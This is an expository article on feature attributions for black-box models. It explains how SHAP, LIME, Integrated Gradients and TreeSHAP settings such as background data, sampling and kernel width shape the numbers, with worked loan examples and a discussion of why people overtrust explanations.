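# Feature attributions for black-box models: how approximation choices shape them and why people overtrust them

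## What a feature attribution is and which choices produce it

A feature attribution divides a single prediction of a machine-learning model among the model's inputs by giving each input a number. Lenders, hospitals and public agencies use these numbers to justify decisions to the people affected and to guide the staff who review those decisions. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a loan applicant whom a credit model turns down. The first explanation lists her credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the top three factors. A second run on the same model and the same applicant lists her savings, checking account and credit history instead. The difference comes from how the software computes the attribution.

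The model in this example is a black box, meaning that its users either cannot see its inner workings or cannot follow them. A lender that buys credit scores from an outside company sees only the scores, while a lender that trained its own neural network can print out every weight and still not know why one applicant failed. A post hoc explanation is one that a separate procedure computes after training. A simple points table, which gives each answer on the form a fixed score, doesn't need one because users can read the reasons in the table itself.

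Feature attribution is a narrow form of post hoc explanation. Other forms include similar past cases and counterfactuals (small changes to the input that would have reversed the decision). *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics, defines feature attribution as splitting one prediction into one contribution per feature, and separates it from causal analysis. An attribution of 0.2 to savings does not mean that the applicant's score would move by 0.2 if she saved more. The explainer is the procedure that computes these contributions, including all its settings.

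Most explainers aim for additivity, meaning that the attributions add up to the prediction minus a reference prediction. If the model predicts a 70 percent risk that an applicant will default and the reference prediction is 30 percent, the attributions add up to 40 percentage points. Papers also call this property completeness, efficiency or local accuracy. Every additive attribution therefore compares the prediction with a reference, which the user must choose or leave to the software's default.

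### SHAP and KernelSHAP

SHAP uses a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 for dividing a payoff among players who cooperate. Lundberg and Lee (2017) built a family of attribution methods on that rule in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treating the features as players and the prediction as the payoff.

The calculation starts from coalitions. A coalition is a set of features that the procedure treats as present, while it treats all the others as absent. Few models accept an input with blanks, so the software fills the gaps from background data, a set of rows that usually comes from the training data. Hwang and colleagues use an applicant with a good payment history, low savings and a large loan. For the coalition that contains only payment history, the software keeps "good", copies savings and loan size from a background row, and runs the model.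 It does the same with every other background row and averages the outputs. That average is the value of the coalition:

$$v(S)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f\left(x_S,\; z^{(k)}_{\bar S}\right)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x_S$ holds the applicant's values for the features in the coalition $S$, and $z^{(k)}_{\bar S}$ holds the values of the remaining features in the $k$-th of $K$ background rows. The value of the empty coalition is the reference prediction, which is the average prediction over the background data. The value of the full coalition is the model's prediction for the applicant.

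The Shapley value of feature $i$ is then

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where $N$ is the set of all $d$ features. The bracket measures how far the value moves when feature $i$ joins a coalition. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orderings of the features in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. Three features have six orderings. Payment history comes first in two of them, so its effect on the empty coalition has a weight of 1/3. Its effect after savings alone has a weight of 1/6, its effect after loan size alone another 1/6, and its effect after both 1/3.

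The sum quickly becomes too long to compute as the number of features grows. The credit data behind the refused loan has 16 features, which make 65,536 coalitions. With 100 background rows, an exact answer for one applicant takes about 6.5 million runs of the model.

KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP for any kind of model, gets round this with a regression. It describes each coalition by a row of ones and zeros, with $z_i=1$ if feature $i$ is present, and fits the linear formula $\phi_0+\sum_i \phi_i z_i$ to the coalition values by weighted least squares. The weight of a coalition of size $s$ is

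$$\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{s}\,s\,(d-s)}$$

With 16 features, a coalition of one feature gets 3,432 times as much weight as a coalition of eight. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values when the fit includes every coalition. In practice, KernelSHAP fits the formula to a sample of coalitions. The SHAP library's documentation gives the default sample size as twice the number of features plus 2,048, which for 16 features is 2,080, or about 3 percent of the coalitions.

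KernelSHAP gives infinite weight to the empty and full coalitions, so its fit has to pass through both. Its attributions therefore add up to the right total no matter how few coalitions it samples. Checking the sum gives a user no information about whether the individual attributions are accurate.

The usual computation also differs from the definition in the original paper. Lundberg and Lee defined the value of a coalition as the expected prediction given the values of the features that are present. For an applicant with a good payment history, that would be the average prediction over people who also have one. Because such averages are hard to estimate, they then assume that the features are independent, which allows the missing values to be filled in from any background row. Real features are rarely independent. If people with good payment histories tend to have savings, the software will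 create many applicants with a good history and no savings, a rare combination in reality, and the attribution will depend on the model's predictions for them. Sarpong and Commey call the original definition conditional and the usual computation interventional, and note that the two agree only when the features are independent.

Users often cite a uniqueness proof as a reason to prefer SHAP, but the proof takes the way of filling in absent features as given, which weakens the argument. Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values satisfy additivity while also giving a missing feature zero and never lowering a feature's attribution when the model comes to depend on it more. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) points out that people apply the Shapley value to models in many ways, with very different results, and concludes that this makes the uniqueness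 result meaningless. Some of these ways even give credit to features that the model never uses.

### LIME

LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), is based on the idea that a complicated model may be almost linear in a small enough neighbourhood of one input. The procedure has three steps.

1. The software makes random variations of the input. For a text it deletes random words, and for a photograph it greys out random patches. For a row in a table it draws new values at random, on the basis of statistics from the training data. It runs the black box on each variation.
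2. It gives each variation $z$ a weight that shrinks as its distance $D$ from the original $x$ grows. A setting called the kernel width, $\sigma$, controls how quickly the weight falls: $\pi_x(z)=e^{-(D/\sigma)^2}$. A variation at distance $\sigma$ has a weight of 0.37, and one at twice that distance has a weight of 0.02.
3. It fits a linear model $g$ to the black box's outputs by minimising $\sum \pi_x(z)\,(f(z)-g(z))^2$, usually with a cap on the number of features. The coefficients of this small linear model are the attribution.

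LIME's linear model has the same form as KernelSHAP's, and Lundberg and Lee showed that the two methods differ mainly in their weights. LIME sets its weights by a rule of thumb, so its coefficients do not generally add up to the prediction minus a reference prediction, as additivity requires.

The defaults described in the LIME library's documentation strongly affect attributions for tabular data. The kernel width is 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns, which gives 3 for 16 columns and 7.5 for 100. The software centres its random values for numerical columns on the average of the training data, which may be far from the applicant, so only the weighting makes the fit local. It also divides every numerical column into quartiles. The bar labelled "age" therefore represents the difference between being inside and outside the applicant's age quartile, and two people at opposite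 ends of a quartile count as the same age.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that no straight line will describe a model well if the model bends sharply even close to the input. They also acknowledged that an explainer that can only switch patches of a picture on and off can't explain why a model classes sepia-toned photographs as "retro", since the tone is in every patch.

### Integrated Gradients

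Integrated Gradients works only on models with usable gradients, in practice mostly neural networks. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes as one input changes slightly. The user also needs access to the model's internals, so the model is a black box only in the sense that it is too complex to follow. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) begins by explaining why the gradient at the input itself makes a poor attribution. Suppose the output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so the feature would get no credit even though the output depends on nothing else.

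The remedy is to add up gradients along the whole way from a baseline, a single reference input, to the input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the point moves in a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$. The integral is the average gradient along that line, and the factor in front is the distance feature $i$ travels. In the small example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on half the path and 0 on the other half, so the average is 1/2. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full rise in output. In general, the attributions add up to $f(x)-f(x')$.

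The baseline should represent the absence of signal. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image for object recognition and an all-zero vector for text, and advise developers to check that the model's score at the baseline is near zero. With a black baseline, a pixel that is already black in the photograph has $x_i=x_i'$, so the formula gives it zero attribution, however strongly the output depends on it.

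Software approximates the integral with a sum over a number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually come within 5 percent of the integral, but used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network because its output curves so much. They recommend comparing the sum of the attributions with $f(x)-f(x')$ and adding steps if the two disagree. Unlike with KernelSHAP, a mismatch in the total here indicates approximation error. The reference page for Captum's implementation, *Integrated Gradients*, lists 50 steps and a baseline of zero as the defaults. Captum returns the size of the mismatch only if the user asks for it. If a table's columns haven't been rescaled, a baseline of zero represents an applicant aged 0 with an income of 0.

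### Three kinds of dependence

All these settings influence the numbers, but they do so in ways that call for different responses.

An explainer's target quantity is the number it would return with unlimited computation once its settings are fixed. The method, background data, baseline and kernel width all help define this quantity, so changing one of them changes the question the user is asking. For example, take a model that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives the whole output of 1 to the smaller input, while the Shapley value gives each input 1/2. Both results are correct for their own targets, so more computation would not remove the difference. Sundararajan and colleagues, who report this example, call the preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

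Estimation error is the gap between the attribution that the software computed and the target quantity. It comes from sampling too few coalitions or variations, or taking too few steps, and it shrinks as the number of samples or steps increases. The random seed, the number from which the software generates its random draws, affects the estimation error but not the target quantity.

The model itself may also have changed. A lender that retrains its model, perhaps on the same data with a different random seed, can get one that is equally accurate but works differently. Researchers call the existence of many such models model multiplicity, or the Rashomon effect. If the attributions differ after retraining, each may be correct for its own model.

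The table sorts the main settings in this way, with defaults from the documentation of SHAP, LIME and Captum.

| Setting | Method | Default | What a change affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background data | SHAP | None, the user supplies it | The question |
| Output scale | SHAP | The model's own output, often a probability | The question |
| Number of features kept | KernelSHAP | 10 | The question |
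| Number of coalitions | KernelSHAP | 2 × features + 2,048 | Estimation error |
| Kernel width | LIME | 0.75 × √columns | The question |
| Binning of numerical columns | LIME | Quartiles | The question |
| Number of variations | LIME | 5,000 | Estimation error |
| Baseline | Integrated Gradients | Zero | The question |
| Number of steps | Integrated Gradients | 50 | Estimation error |
| Random seed | KernelSHAP, LIME | None in LIME | Estimation error |
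| Retraining | Any | Outside the explainer | The model |

The limit of ten features became KernelSHAP's default in version 0.47.0 of the library. With this limit, at least six of a credit model's 16 inputs get an attribution of exactly zero, and a reader could easily conclude that the model ignores them.

The output scale matters because equal changes in probability can be unequal changes in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. Going from 0.50 to 0.59 and going from 0.90 to 0.99 both add nine points of probability, but the first adds 0.36 to the log-odds and the second adds 2.40. A Shapley value averages changes in output that start from different values, so switching scales can reorder the features. When binning is switched off, LIME's coefficients are slopes, which have different units from Shapley values, so the lengths of LIME and SHAP bars are not comparable.

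The choice of background data can either define the question or affect only how well the answer is estimated. Another class in the SHAP library uses at most 100 background rows by default and draws a random subsample if it receives more. If the user meant to compare the applicant with everyone in the training data, the 100 rows give an estimate of that comparison, and the difference between two draws is estimation error. If the user deliberately chose 100 people, such as applicants the bank accepted, those people define the question, and choosing another 100 would change it. The software treats both cases alike, since they differ only in the user's intention, which few users write down.

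Feature encoding, the form in which the data reaches the model, is just as easy to overlook. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) trained a random forest (an average over many decision trees) on US census data to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. The model had 12 understandable features, but its internal encoding spread them over 106 columns. An explainer run on those columns would have given occupation alone 15 separate attributions.

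Patel then kept the model fixed and rounded people's ages into bins before the model received them. With three bins of equal width, the model received an age of 29.2 for everyone under 41.3. Patel proved that, for KernelSHAP, this is exactly equivalent to explaining the unchanged model for a person of a different age, against background people of different ages. Under the sorting above, binning therefore changes the question, even though every setting of the explainer stayed the same. Depending on the bins, the predicted class flipped for only 0.8 to 5.8 percent of the 120 people in the test, but 45 to 94 percent kept their predicted class and got a substantially different SHAP attribution, meaning that the change was larger than 95 percent of those produced by a new seed alone. The order of the features hardly changed, so a reader who looked only at the top three would usually have missed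 the difference, even though the figure for age had changed.

Two terms for the quality of an attribution build on this sorting. Stability is how little an attribution changes when something that should not matter changes, such as the seed. Faithfulness is how well it reflects what the model does. They are easy to confuse because an unstable attribution is rarely faithful, but a stable one can still be unfaithful. Integrated Gradients involves no random draws, so rerunning it on the same model gives the same result, including any error from using too few steps. An explainer that named the same three features for every applicant would be perfectly stable but worthless. Whether an attribution should stay the same after retraining is debatable. An applicant may well feel that the reasons for a refusal should survive a routine update of the model, but an attribution that stayed the same when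 the model changed would be unfaithful.

### Why the bar chart hides the choices

Users mostly see attributions as a bar chart, with a feature name and a number to two or three decimals beside each bar. The decimals come from the computer's arithmetic, so a KernelSHAP run on 50 coalitions prints as many as a run on 50,000. The chart usually doesn't list the background data, the kernel width or the seed, and a single run doesn't show how much the next would differ. The bar for savings could be 0.14 because the model relies on savings, because the background rows happened to contain wealthy people, or because of an unlucky draw, and it would look the same in each case. When two charts differ, users also can't tell from the charts alone whether they came from different models or from the same one.

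Some of the missing information is readily available. LIME computes how well its linear model fits the black box near the input, and Ribeiro and colleagues proposed in 2016 that users should see such an estimate with the explanation. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method relies on assumptions and want authors to publish those assumptions with every ranking. Both proposals would help a reader who knows what a background distribution is. The loan applicant is in a harder position because she has only one chart and can't run the software again.

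### Trust in an explanation and trust in a model

Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish between trusting a prediction enough to act on it and trusting a model enough to deploy it. Both are forms of trust in the model. Trust in an explanation, by contrast, is the belief that the attribution correctly describes what the model did.

Trust in an explanation can conflict with trust in the model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it classified 94 percent of unseen posts correctly. LIME's explanation of one prediction put weight on words such as "Posting", which comes from the message header. The word appeared in 22 percent of the training posts, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism group. Anyone who trusted the explanation had good reason to distrust the classifier, despite its accuracy.

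An attribution can also increase trust in a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a doctor whose software predicts flu and lists sneezing and headache as evidence for it and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The doctor compares the list with medical knowledge and decides whether to accept the diagnosis. That check works only if the list is faithful to the model. If the model relied on something irrelevant, such as the patient's ID number, but the explainer still produced a sensible list of symptoms, the doctor would trust a bad model more than before. Overtrust is more confidence in an explanation or a model than its reliability supports. It is a state of mind, unlike overreliance, which is the act of following a model's advice when it is wrong.

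Overtrusting the explanation harms the loan applicant even if the model is excellent and the refusal was correct. She will ask for a smaller loan or a different term if she believes the first list, but build up her savings if she believes the second.

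## Worked calculations: how reference data and sampling set the numbers

A model with two yes-or-no inputs is small enough to explain by hand. Suppose a lender's model gives an applicant 10 points if she has both a steady income ($x_1=1$) and a clean payment record ($x_2=1$), and no points otherwise, so $f=10\,x_1x_2$. For an applicant who has both, SHAP has to divide the 10 points between income and record.

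The first case uses a single background row, (0,0), a person who has neither feature. When absent features are filled in from that row, the full coalition has a value of 10 and every other coalition has a value of 0. Income adds 0 if it joins first and 10 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is the average, 5. The payment record also gets 5. Replacing the background row changes the coalition values and therefore how the 10 is split.

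| Background row | Neither present | Income only | Record only | Both | Attribution to income | Attribution to record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| (0,1) | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| (1,0) | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

All three answers are correct. Income makes the whole difference when the comparison is with someone who lacks only a steady income, and the record does when the comparison is with someone who lacks only a clean record. In every row, the reference prediction is 0 and the attributions add up to 10, so the additivity check passes each time and we can't use it to identify which background the software used. Hentschel (2026), in *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution*, states that, in general, the total depends on the background only through its average prediction, while the split depends on everything in it.

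### Drawing the background at random

Most users supply many background rows. The Shapley value under several rows is the average of the values under each row alone, which makes the effect of a random draw easy to calculate. Suppose the software draws $K$ rows from a population in which half the people are (0,1) and half are (1,0), and that $M$ of the drawn rows are (0,1). Those rows each contribute 10 to income's attribution and the others contribute nothing:

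$$\phi_1=\frac{10M}{K},\qquad \text{mean } 5,\qquad \text{standard deviation } \frac{5}{\sqrt{K}}$$

With 100 rows the standard deviation is 0.5, so an ordinary run might give income 5.5 and the record 4.5. With 10,000 rows it is 0.05, but the ranking is no more stable. Because the two true values are equal, income ranks higher in half of all untied runs, whether $K$ is 11 or 10,000. An applicant who is told only the "main reason" is therefore told one of two equally important features, picked by chance.

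Additivity makes the ranking less reliable than it would be if the two attributions had independent errors. They must sum to 10, so any error that raises income's attribution lowers the record's by the same amount. The gap between them has a standard deviation of $10/\sqrt{K}$, compared with $7.1/\sqrt{K}$ for independent errors of the same size.

Some users avoid the random draw by clustering the data and using the cluster averages as background rows. In this example, a single cluster has its centre at (0.5, 0.5), where the model returns 2.5. The attributions become 3.75 each and add up to 7.5. They are the same in every run, but they compare the applicant with a person whose value for steady income is 0.5, halfway between no and yes. Hwang and colleagues therefore treat random rows and cluster summaries as having different target quantities, so a difference between their results isn't necessarily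 an error in either.

### Two rules for filling in absent features

Choosing the rows still leaves open how to use them. The marginal rule is another name for the interventional computation, which fills gaps from any background row, and its rival is the conditional rule of the original SHAP definition. In symbols, with $X$ a random person from the data:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr],\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

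A second small model, $f=x_1$, shows the difference. Half the population has $x_1=1$ and half has $x_1=0$. The column $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$, but the model does not use it. For a person at (1,1), the two rules give these values.

| Rule | Neither present | $x_1$ only | $x_2$ only | Both | Attribution to $x_1$ | Attribution to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
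| Conditional | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The two rules differ only in the "$x_2$ only" column. The marginal rule draws $x_1$ from the whole population, where it averages 0.5. The conditional rule draws $x_1$ from people with $x_2=1$, who all have $x_1=1$. The conditional rule therefore gives half the credit to $x_2$, which the model never uses.

A small change to the model makes this look less like a defect. Suppose $f=6x_1-5x_2$. Since the two columns are always equal, this model makes the same prediction as the old one for every real person. The conditional attributions stay at 0.25 each. The marginal ones become 3 and −2.5, because the marginal rule runs the model on inputs with $x_1=1$ and $x_2=0$, which no real person has. The coefficients 6 and −5 matter to an engineer who wants to know what the formula does, but they don't explain why real people get different predictions.

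### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that this disagreement is about what the attributions are for. Marginal attributions are true to the model, since they give zero to any feature it ignores, while conditional attributions are true to the data, since they follow its correlations. On this view, neither rule is right in general. Critics object that conditional attributions can credit unused features and that marginal attributions can rely on predictions for impossible inputs, but the paper treats these as drawbacks of legitimate choices.

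One of Chen and colleagues' linear examples is the model $x_1+2x_2+3x_3$ at the input (1,1,1), where all features have mean 0 and variance 1. If the features are independent, the marginal and conditional rules both give attributions of 1, 2 and 3. If $x_2$ and $x_3$ have a correlation of $\rho$, their conditional attributions become $2+\rho/2$ and $3-\rho/2$, which both approach 2.5 as the correlation approaches 1. Chen and colleagues also used data from a US health survey of 25,535 people to train a linear model of five-year mortality on age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Because the model left out body mass index, the marginal rule gave it no attribution, but the conditional rule gave it some because it is correlated with the features in the model. They suggest this could help find models that depend on a protected characteristic through stand-ins, though they add that an ordinary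 correlation analysis can do that too.

They support the marginal rule with a test on loans. They trained a logistic regression on data from the lending site LendingClub, ranked each applicant's features by attribution, and set them to the population average one by one in that order. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. However, the test favours that ranking by design. For a linear model, the marginal attribution is $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, where $\beta_i$ is the feature's coefficient and $\mu_i$ its average, and this is exactly the amount by which the log-odds fall when the feature is set to its average. The test also assumes that an applicant can change one feature while everything correlated with it stays the same.

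An experiment from biology supports the conditional rule. It used real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. A Lasso, a linear regression that keeps few features, tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. The conditional rule spread credit across the group and recovered more of the 40 true genes. Switching to an elastic net, a regression that keeps correlated features together, achieved much the same with the marginal rule. The switch took seconds, while preparing the conditional attributions took six hours. A researcher who cares about the data can therefore often get what she needs by choosing another model and keeping the marginal rule.

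*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third approach, in which attributions depend on the causal relations between features. For the copied column, it gives each feature 0.25 if $x_2$ causes $x_1$, because setting $x_2$ to 1 would then make $x_1$ equal 1. If $x_1$ causes $x_2$, or if something else causes both, it gives 0.5 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$. This settles the dispute only for people who know the causal structure, which lenders rarely do.

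In September 2026, *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) used the conditional rule but called the choice between it and the marginal rule "not a settled matter." Papers also describe normal practice differently. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard in the field, whereas *RelShap* (2026) identifies default KernelSHAP as the most widely deployed form of the marginal version. A paper that reports "SHAP values" without naming the rule may have used either.

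The conditional rule also introduces its own error because the software has to estimate the unknown distribution of the absent features given the present ones, for instance by assuming that the data follow a multivariate normal distribution. If that assumption is wrong, sampling more coalitions won't correct the resulting error in the attributions.

### How many samples a ranking needs

Suppose that the user has settled the background and the rule, and that the explainer estimates attributions by averaging random samples. Two features have true attributions that differ by $\Delta$, and a single sample of the difference has a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The average of $n$ independent samples has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, so the chance of printing the two features in the wrong order is approximately

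$$P(\text{wrong order})=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta\sqrt{n}}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\Delta=0.01$ and $\sigma=0.1$, 100 samples put the features in the wrong order 16 percent of the time and 400 samples 2 percent. Two users who each run 100 samples with different seeds will get opposite orders 27 percent of the time.

The same formula gives the number of samples needed for a chosen risk of putting two features in the wrong order. Here, a 1 percent risk requires about 540 samples. If the true gap were 0.001, it would require about 54,000, because the number of samples grows with the square of $\sigma/\Delta$. A full ranking is more likely to contain an error than a single pair. Sixteen features have 15 neighbouring pairs, and if each pair independently had a 2.3 percent chance of being in the wrong order, about 29 percent of charts would contain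 at least one wrong order.

### What is known about KernelSHAP's variance

KernelSHAP fits a regression instead of taking a plain average, so the formula applies to it only if its variance also falls in proportion to $1/n$. That variance is hard to derive because the estimate multiplies the inverse of a random matrix, which records which features occur together in the sampled coalitions, by a random vector, which links those coalitions to their values. Covert and Lee (2020) proved in *Improving KernelSHAP* that the estimate converges on the Shapley values, but they could not prove that it is unbiased for a finite sample.

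They therefore built a variant that is easier to analyse, which uses the matrix's known exact form and estimates only the vector. They proved that this variant is unbiased and that its variance falls as $1/n$. They then compared the two versions on a prediction from census income data over 250 runs. Nearly all of the original's error came from variance rather than bias. Its variance multiplied by the number of samples stayed constant as the samples grew, which matches a $1/n$ rate, though they did not prove this rate for the original.

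To reach the same accuracy, the variant needed about 30 times as many samples as the original KernelSHAP on the census data, and well over 1,000 times as many on the German credit data. The algebra of the regression partly explains this. If the features contribute to the output without interacting, KernelSHAP's linear formula fits every coalition perfectly, so any sample large enough to determine the coefficients gives the exact answer. The original's sampling error therefore comes only from interactions between features, while the variant's also comes from the additive parts of the model.

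Covert and Lee found that paired sampling cut the number of samples needed ninefold on average over four datasets. Whenever the software draws a coalition, it also evaluates the opposite coalition, in which present and absent features change places. *Shapley Values* (2025) later proved that the errors of the paired version approach a normal distribution and that pairing helps. In *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement*, Aanes (2026) tried drawing each coalition at most once and got results similar to those of the best existing version in the R package shapr.

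Covert and Lee also proposed a stopping rule, since KernelSHAP came with no guidance on how many samples are enough. The software stops sampling once the largest standard deviation among the attribution estimates is below, say, 1 percent of the distance between the highest and lowest attribution. If the attributions run from −0.10 to 0.30, the threshold is 0.004. That is precise enough to draw the chart, but two features whose attributions differ by 0.01 could still come out in the wrong order about 4 percent of the time, even if their errors were independent. A user who needs the order of two particular features should base the threshold on the difference between their attributions.

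All these results take the coalition values as known, so they hold for one fixed set of background rows. The $f=10\,x_1x_2$ model has only four coalitions. KernelSHAP can evaluate all of them, so its coalition error is zero, but the ranking still flips at random with each new draw of background rows. The same can happen with real tables that have up to 11 features, because the library's default of $2d+2{,}048$ coalitions exceeds the total number of coalitions, and the background is then the only source of sampling error.

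### LIME's kernel width

Kernel width in LIME affects both the size of the neighbourhood being explained and the estimation error. A narrow kernel leaves few variations with appreciable weight, so the coefficients vary more from run to run. In *OptiLIME*, Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020) found that as they widened the kernel, repeated runs agreed better but the linear model fitted the black box less well. They propose setting a minimum fit in advance and using the widest kernel that reaches it. This makes the compromise explicit, though somebody still has to choose the minimum.

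The theory shows that a poor width can do worse than add noise. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, derived LIME's coefficients for the simplest possible black box, a linear one, using a slightly simplified version of the method. With binned features, a coefficient compares the average output of variations inside the input's bin with the average output of those outside it. The weights pull the variations towards the input, so their weighted centre lies between the data average $\mu$ and the input $\xi$:

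$$\tilde\mu=\frac{\nu^2\mu+s^2\xi}{\nu^2+s^2}$$

Here $\nu$ is the kernel width and $s$ is the standard deviation of the sampled values. If this centre is in the middle of the bin, the variations inside and outside the bin have the same average, so the coefficient is zero however steep the model's slope is.

Suppose a feature has average 0 and standard deviation 1, and the input is 0.5. This input falls in the quartile from 0 to 0.67, whose middle is 0.34. If the model's output rises by 10 for each unit of the feature, Garreau and von Luxburg's formula gives a coefficient of about 1.3 at a width of 1, zero at a width of 0.70 and −1.1 at a width of 0.5. The last has the wrong sign even though the model is a straight line, and more sampling will not correct it because the estimate converges to that value. They showed a coefficient vanishing in this way with the model $10x_1-10x_2$. At a width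 of 1 the two coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1, although the slopes are equally steep, and at 0.53 the second coefficient vanished. They found no principled way to choose the width.

Users of the standard software are less exposed to this problem. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) later analysed the default version, which gives each variation a weight of $\exp(-m/2\nu^2)$, where $m$ is the number of columns in which the variation falls outside the input's bin. With this weighting, the coefficients for a linear model do not depend on the width $\nu$. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) found the same for linear models of images. For nonlinear models, the coefficients go to zero at very small widths and level off at large ones. In between they can change sign, as one did for a model trained on wine data.

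Garreau and von Luxburg consider the default width satisfactory because it is large enough to avoid the troublesome range. But at that width the explanation is hardly local. With 16 columns and the default width of 3, a variation that lands outside the applicant's bin on every column still has 41 percent of the maximum weight. The coefficient therefore mostly compares people in the applicant's bin with the population at large. That comparison is reasonable, but it is not what the name "local" leads users to expect.

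The choice of bins can also reduce a feature's coefficient to zero. Suppose a feature is spread evenly from −10 to 10, the input is 1 and the model's slope is 1. With four bins, the input falls into the bin from 0 to 5, and LIME's coefficient is 3.3. With five bins, it falls into the central bin from −2 to 2, whose average equals the average of the other four, so the coefficient is zero. Garreau and von Luxburg confirmed this on a linear model with ten features, where changing from four bins to five reduced all ten coefficients to nearly zero.

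### What exact explainers leave open

Some explainers don't sample coalitions. For a linear model with the marginal rule, the formula $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$ gives the Shapley values. TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for decision trees and models that combine many trees, follows the branches of each tree to compute the full sum over coalitions in a practical amount of time. With fixed settings, it computes its target quantity exactly, so a second run returns the same numbers.

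The user still has to choose how to treat absent features. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) compares three ways of doing so on one small tree, and a loan example with made-up numbers shows how they differ. A tree splits first on income and then, for low incomes, on savings. It predicts a risk of 1 for low income with small savings and 0 for low income with large savings. Of the 100 people in the training data, 40 have low incomes, and 30 of those 40 have small savings. Across all 100, 50 have small savings. The applicant has a low income, and her savings count as absent.

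- Path-dependent TreeSHAP uses the training rows that reached the savings split, and returns 30/40, or 0.75.
- Interventional TreeSHAP with all 100 people as background returns 50/100, or 0.5.
- A single baseline person has either small or large savings, so the value is 1 or 0.

*From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* calls the version with a full background the most accurate, but it measures accuracy against the marginal rule, so this conclusion applies only to users who want that rule. Recent TreeSHAP releases have switched to the interventional version by default, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*. An analyst who reruns an old script with those releases may get different attributions for the same model.

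TreeSHAP's attributions are exact only for the background rows it is given. If the software draws 100 rows from a larger dataset, TreeSHAP computes the exact attribution for those 100 rows, but this does not reduce the randomness that comes from drawing them, as in the $f=10\,x_1x_2$ example.

### Letting the question choose the background

Hentschel argued in July 2026 that the background looks arbitrary only because users haven't said what they want to know, and that they should choose the question first and then a background that fits it. The proposal starts with the question of why a model gave this prediction instead of its average one, which the usual backgrounds fit badly. For the model $(x_1-1)^2+x_2$, where both features have mean 0 and variance 1, the average prediction is 2, but a person with average features gets a prediction of 1. A baseline at the average person therefore explains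 the difference from 1 instead of the difference from 2. The average prediction over a random sample is roughly right, but the sample mixes people with very high predictions and people with very low ones.

Hentschel builds the background from real rows whose predictions are close to the average. The software computes the model's prediction for every row, takes a fixed number of rows with predictions nearest the average, and shifts the selection toward higher or lower predictions until its mean prediction is as close to the average as possible. Ordinary SHAP then uses those rows as the background, which is the same every time because no rows are drawn at random. In a test on images of handwritten digits, redrawing 100 random background images changed the attributions by about 10 percent of their typical size, while Hentschel's rule produced no change. Any fixed rule would also produce no change,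 so this result doesn't show that the rule chooses a good background.

The right reference rows depend on the question. To explain why a lender refused an applicant instead of accepting her, Hentschel would compare her with people close to the cut-off. This can change which reason ranks first. Suppose a risk score is the sum of points for debt and late payments, and an applicant has 6 points for debt and 4 for late payments. The average borrower has 2 for each, so debt gets 4, late payments get 2, and debt is the main reason for her high score. Borrowers at the cut-off of 7 have 5 for debt and 2 for late payments. Compared with them, debt gets only 1 and late payments get 2, so late payments are the main reason for the refusal, which is what she asked the lender to explain.

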